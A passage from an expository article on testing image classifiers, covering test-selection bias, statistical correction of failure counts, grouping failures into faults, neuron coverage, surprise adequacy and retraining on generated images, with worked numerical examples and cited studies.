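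The same bias arises without a generator, when testers choose which existing images to label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, compared 15 ways of choosing 50 to 200 items from a larger pool. One method, DSA, tends to select items unlike the training data. On 10,000 MNIST digits, the network LeNet-5 was 98.68 percent accurate. Random selection found one of its errors on average, and DSA found 60. Estimating accuracy from the images DSA chose would have given about 48 percent. Across all 22 classification settings, which also included film reviews and Android apps, such estimates were off by an average of 73 percentage points with DSA and 2 points with random selection.

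A tester can correct for a bias of known size. Suppose a camera takes 10 percent of its pictures at night, and the classifier is wrong on 8 percent of night pictures and 1 percent of day pictures. Its failure rate is 0.10 × 8 + 0.90 × 1 = 1.7 percent. A test set that is half night pictures would give 4.5 percent, but the tester can correct this by weighting the night and day failure rates by 0.10 and 0.90. The same correction doesn't work for images found by a search, because nobody knows how likely the search was to return each one.

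Labelling a random sample of images from actual use gives a direct estimate of the classifier's error rate. If the classifier is wrong on 20 out of 1,000, the estimate is 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 to 3.1 percent. The methods described earlier for unlabelled images avoid this labelling, but their estimates are often off by several percentage points.

### Correcting the count of failures

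Some of the 500 apparent failures will be false alarms. People can estimate how many by checking a random sample. Suppose they check 100 and confirm 60 as true failures. The estimated share is p = 0.60, so the estimated number of true failures is 0.60 × 500 = 300. The standard error of the share is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.60 × 0.40/100) ≈ 0.049.

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.50 to 0.70, or roughly 250 to 350 true failures. Correcting for the fact that the sample covers a fifth of the images would narrow it slightly. If people checked 250 images and confirmed the same share, the interval would shrink to about 280 to 320.

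The sample has to be random, because checking the first 100 images could mislead if the generator worked through the digits in order. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, people confirmed far fewer of the generated 1s than of the other digits. A tester who expects such differences can sample each class separately and add up the estimates.

An automatic judge can check all 500 images, but the tester then has to correct for its mistakes. Let a be the share of true failures that the judge accepts, b the share of false alarms that it accepts, and q the share of all images that it accepts. Then q = ap + b(1 − p), which gives

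p = (q − b)/(a − b).

If the judge accepts 350 of the 500 images, q is 0.70. With a = 0.90 and b = 0.40, p is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, or 300 true failures again. But if b is really 0.50, p falls to 0.50 and the estimate to 250. The tester therefore needs human verdicts to measure a and b, preferably on images from the same generator. The same formula can correct for mistakes by the people who check the images, if someone has measured their error rates.

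The oracle can also miss failures, as when a 9 has turned into a 4 and the classifier still outputs 9. Checking the apparent failures can't reveal these errors, because the test recorded them as passes. Suppose the generator made 10,000 images in all, so 9,500 passed. People check a random 200 of those and find the classifier was wrong on four, or 2 percent. That suggests 190 missed failures and raises the estimated total from 300 to 490.

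This second estimate is much less certain. Finding four errors in the 200 passes that people checked is compatible with a true share of about 0.5 to 5 percent, or roughly 50 to 480 missed failures. Even if people had found none, the 95 percent upper limit would be about 1.5 percent, or around 140 failures. Passes are usually so numerous that a small share of mistakes among them can outnumber all the false alarms. The corrected total of 490 failures in 10,000 describes only the generated images, not the failure rate in use.

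### Grouping failures into faults

One fault can cause hundreds of failures, so a tool that finds more failures hasn't necessarily found more faults. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, call comparisons based on failure counts highly misleading for this reason. They estimate the number of faults by grouping the misclassified images:

1. The network VGG-16 turns each misclassified image into a long list of features.
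2. A program shortens the lists while trying to keep similar images close together.
3. A clustering algorithm forms a group wherever many images lie close together, and can leave isolated images out.

Each group counts as one fault, and a test set detects the fault if it contains at least one image from the group.

Zhang and colleagues used a similar procedure with the ResNet-50 network. This table averages their published results over the seven settings with handwritten digits, where each method chose 125 images on average. Uncertainty here means 1 minus the sum of the squared confidences, which is high when the classifier splits its confidence among several labels.

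| How the images were chosen | Misclassified images | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14 | 3 |
| For neuron coverage | 6 | 1 |
| For uncertainty | 70 | 12 |
| For distance from the training data (DSA) | 86 | 12 |

DSA found more failures than the uncertainty method but no more groups. This mismatch between failures and groups was larger when half of the digits were adversarial examples. In that setting, the network misclassified every image DSA chose, and these images fell into an average of 6.75 groups. Random selection found half as many failures but 11.25 groups.

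Zhang and colleagues checked whether a group represents one fault by retraining a network on 85 percent of the group's images and testing it on the rest. For digits, accuracy rose by an average of 67 points on the held-out images from that group and 21 points on the other groups. This is decent evidence that the groups differ, but it doesn't establish that the errors within a group share a cause, because training on some images tends to help with others that look like them, whatever caused the errors. The 21-point gain also suggests that the groups are not fully separate. With generated images, a group may also reflect the style of one generator.

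Grouping failing images also doesn't explain why the classifier fails on them. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues use CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to describe failures in words. For each concept, such as an object or a colour, they use the training images to estimate how often the classifier fails when that concept is present. Their tool combines these rates with other signals to choose images for labelling. Across three image classifiers, including one for ImageNet, it detected an average of 18.3 percent more faults than the methods they compared it with. A high failure rate for "cloud" would give a tester something specific to investigate, but clouds may just appear alongside the feature that causes the errors.

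Researchers don't agree on what a fault is. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, note that the word can refer to adversarial examples, wrong outputs, programming mistakes or badly chosen training settings. They recommend evaluating tests on deliberately introduced faults, as Dunn and colleagues did with skies and snow. In one such experiment, they made 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them. A set of slightly altered images exposed 46, although the alterations had not changed any of the original classifier's outputs. Images that cause no new failures in one classifier can therefore still help find faults in another version.

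### Neuron coverage

Checking failures takes human effort, so a measure of test quality that needs no labels would be attractive. For ordinary software, testers use code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. A test can't reveal a mistake in a line that it never runs. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as the equivalent for neural networks. For a set of test images T and a threshold t, it is

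(number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / (total number of neurons),

where out(n, x) is the neuron's output for image x, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1 within its layer.

In a layer of five neurons, one image might give outputs of 0.9, 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.6, and another 0.2, 0.8, 0.1, 0 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the two images cover the first, second and fifth neurons, or 60 percent. With a threshold of 0.75, they cover only the first two, or 40 percent. The choice of threshold matters even more in larger networks. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports average coverage of 86 percent with a threshold of 0 and 1 percent with a threshold of 0.75 for the same set of images.

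They then tested whether raising coverage helps to find errors. They added a term rewarding more even neuron activity to two adversarial search methods, and used these to make 2,095 test sets of 100 images for eight networks. Only 2 of the 64 correlations between coverage and the share of successful attacks were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with 44 of 64 correlations in that direction.

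These results are a good reason not to make coverage the goal of a search. They are weaker evidence about coverage as a measure of existing tests, because the added term competes with the attack. The attack's average success rate fell from 65 to 35 percent as the researchers raised the term's weight from zero to the maximum. These rates also depend on assumed labels, and one of the methods allowed pixel changes of 0.1 to 0.3, well above the usual 8/255 for colour photographs. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they don't consider neuron coverage useless.

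In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) examined existing test sets and controlled for their size. Earlier studies had added adversarial images to a test set and taken the rise in coverage as a sign that coverage detects errors. But adding any images can raise coverage. On one common variant of the coverage measure, 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs reached 58.5 percent. Adding another 5,000 ordinary photographs raised coverage to 64.5 percent, while adding 5,000 adversarial images instead raised it to only 63.8 percent.

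The team then made 500 test sets of equal size for each of nine networks and measured seven kinds of coverage. On unaltered data, coverage had no significant correlation with the error rate in 74 percent of cases, and any positive correlation was weak. They point out that the sets had similar error rates, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Even for a network that is wrong on a third of images, the error rates of random sets of 1,000 would typically differ from the average by only about 1.5 percentage points.

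*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 empirical studies and describes the evidence linking coverage to robustness and other qualities as generally discouraging. Among them, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found only a weak link. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that coverage-guided tools find errors mainly because they also search for adversarial examples. DLFuzz and DeepXplore both combine coverage with such a search.

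A 2023 alternative, Neural Coverage, measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary instead of using a threshold. Kim and colleagues show that the value given by its basic formula can fall when a tester adds images. For example, outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100, but adding outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Neural Coverage excludes images that would lower the value, so the result depends on the order of the images. Shuffling the same ImageNet pictures changed the result by up to 10.4 percent.

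In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, choosing images by neuron coverage found the most errors in most of the tests on steering networks. On classification, it found about 9 errors per 125 items, fewer than the 16 found by random selection.

### Surprise adequacy

Surprise adequacy compares a test image with the training data instead of counting active neurons. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) proposes that a good test image should be surprising relative to the training data, but not so surprising that it is unrelated to the task.

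Let a(x) be the list of outputs from one layer of the network for image x. The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training images of the predicted class are packed around a(x), and gives a high score where they are sparse. The distance-based version is the DSA method mentioned above. It finds the closest training image x₁ in the predicted class, then the image x₂ from any other class that is closest to x₁, and computes

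DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(x₁)‖ / ‖a(x₁) − a(x₂)‖.

If the first distance is 6 and the second is 8, the score is 0.75. A score above 1 means the test image is further from the nearest member of its predicted class than that member is from another class, so the output is doubtful.

Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise scores into sections, often 1,000, and measures the share of sections that contain at least one test image. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the likelihood-based version did better than neuron coverage when test sets mixed ordinary and adversarial data. Its correlation with the share of adversarial digits was at least 0.91 for LeNet-5. But when the team lowered the upper limit to leave out the most surprising tenth of the images, the correlation fell to between −0.23 and 0.08. The limit is supposed to exclude irrelevant images, but nobody has a reliable rule for setting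 it.

The digit results show that the distance-based score is more useful for choosing which images to label. But it takes a lot of computation because it compares each test image with much of the training set. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) cut the computing time by up to 97 percent with a more efficient program. According to *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022), the camera company Axis Communications still chose another method, partly because the calculation did not scale to its data.

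### Retraining on generated images

Developers can add failing images to the training data and retrain the classifier, but they need the right labels first. In the earlier example, about 200 of the 500 images are false alarms, and many of those would have a wrong label if developers kept the assumed labels.

When developers add correctly labelled images to the training data, the classifier usually improves on that kind of image, but it is much less certain to improve on ordinary images. Chen, Weissl and Stocco retrained their glasses classifier partly on generated faces, and it did not improve on ordinary faces, though it had little room to improve.

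Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022) measured both effects on MNIST in *Testing Deep Learning Models*. They trained networks on altered digits without selecting for the ones that had caused failures. The network trained on unaltered digits was 99.26 percent accurate on ordinary test digits.

| Alteration | Accuracy on altered digits, ordinary training | Accuracy on altered digits, altered training | Accuracy on ordinary digits, altered training |
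|---|---|---|---|
| Shear, setting 25 | 98.10% | 99.13% | 99.30% |
| Rotation, setting 30 | 96.23% | 99.20% | 99.03% |
| Rotation, setting 90 | 57.04% | 98.45% | 98.72% |
| Shift, setting 0.2 | 56.11% | 98.64% | 98.96% |
| Zoom, 2.5 to 3.5 | 23.56% | 97.18% | 17.21% |

Training on altered digits greatly improved accuracy on digits altered in the same way, but left accuracy on ordinary digits almost unchanged or slightly lower. Training on strongly zoomed digits reduced accuracy on ordinary ones more, probably because the training data no longer contained digits of normal size. Adding altered images to the originals is therefore safer than replacing them.

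Zhang and colleagues retrained networks on real images with correct labels, so generator quality played no part. LeNet-5's accuracy on the remaining digits rose by 0.42 percentage points after training on digits chosen by DSA, and by 0.96 points after training on random ones. Part of the difference arose because DSA had already taken nearly half of the network's 132 errors out of the pool, which limited the possible gain to about 0.73 points, compared with 1.33 for random selection. Random selection still removed a larger share of the remaining errors, 72 percent against 58. But 125 digits add only 0.2 percent to a training set of 60,000, so much of the gain probably came from the additional training rather than the new images.

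Repairs may not carry over between generators. The survey by Guo and colleagues describes an experiment in which retraining on images from a coverage-guided tool failed to correct the errors that a gradient search found, and vice versa. It also cites a 2024 study in which training on many similar failing images made networks more fragile.

### From generated images to real ones

Few experiments directly test whether failures on generated images predict failures on real ones. Error rates can be higher or lower on generated images than on real ones. The digit classifier that Byun and colleagues tested had confirmed errors about a quarter as often on randomly generated digits as on real ones. Before retraining, the glasses classifier was wrong about 20 times as often on generated faces as on ordinary ones. Even a random sample of generated images therefore can't replace a random sample of the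 images a classifier receives in use.

The evidence is better for particular faults. Dunn and colleagues' generated tests often exposed deliberately introduced faults that also caused errors on real pictures, although the researchers knew what to look for. Kim and colleagues noted in 2026 that there was still no comprehensive benchmark for faults that arise by accident.

A tester can check a suspected fault directly on real photographs. Suppose the generated failures suggest that a network mistakes castles for palaces when the sky is clear. The tester collects 200 real photographs of castles under clear skies and 200 under cloudy ones. If the network outputs "palace" for 30 of the first set and 10 of the second, the error rates are 15 and 5 percent, a difference of 10 percentage points with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 to 16. The two sets may also differ in ways other than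 the sky. For example, clear skies are more common in summer, when leafy trees may hide part of a building. Pairs of generated images that differ only in the sky can help rule out such explanations.

The tester can then estimate how much the fault matters in use. If castles under clear skies make up 10 percent of the photographs the network receives, an extra 10 percentage points of error on them adds about one percentage point to its overall failure rate. If they make up 0.1 percent, the same fault adds about a hundredth of a percentage point.
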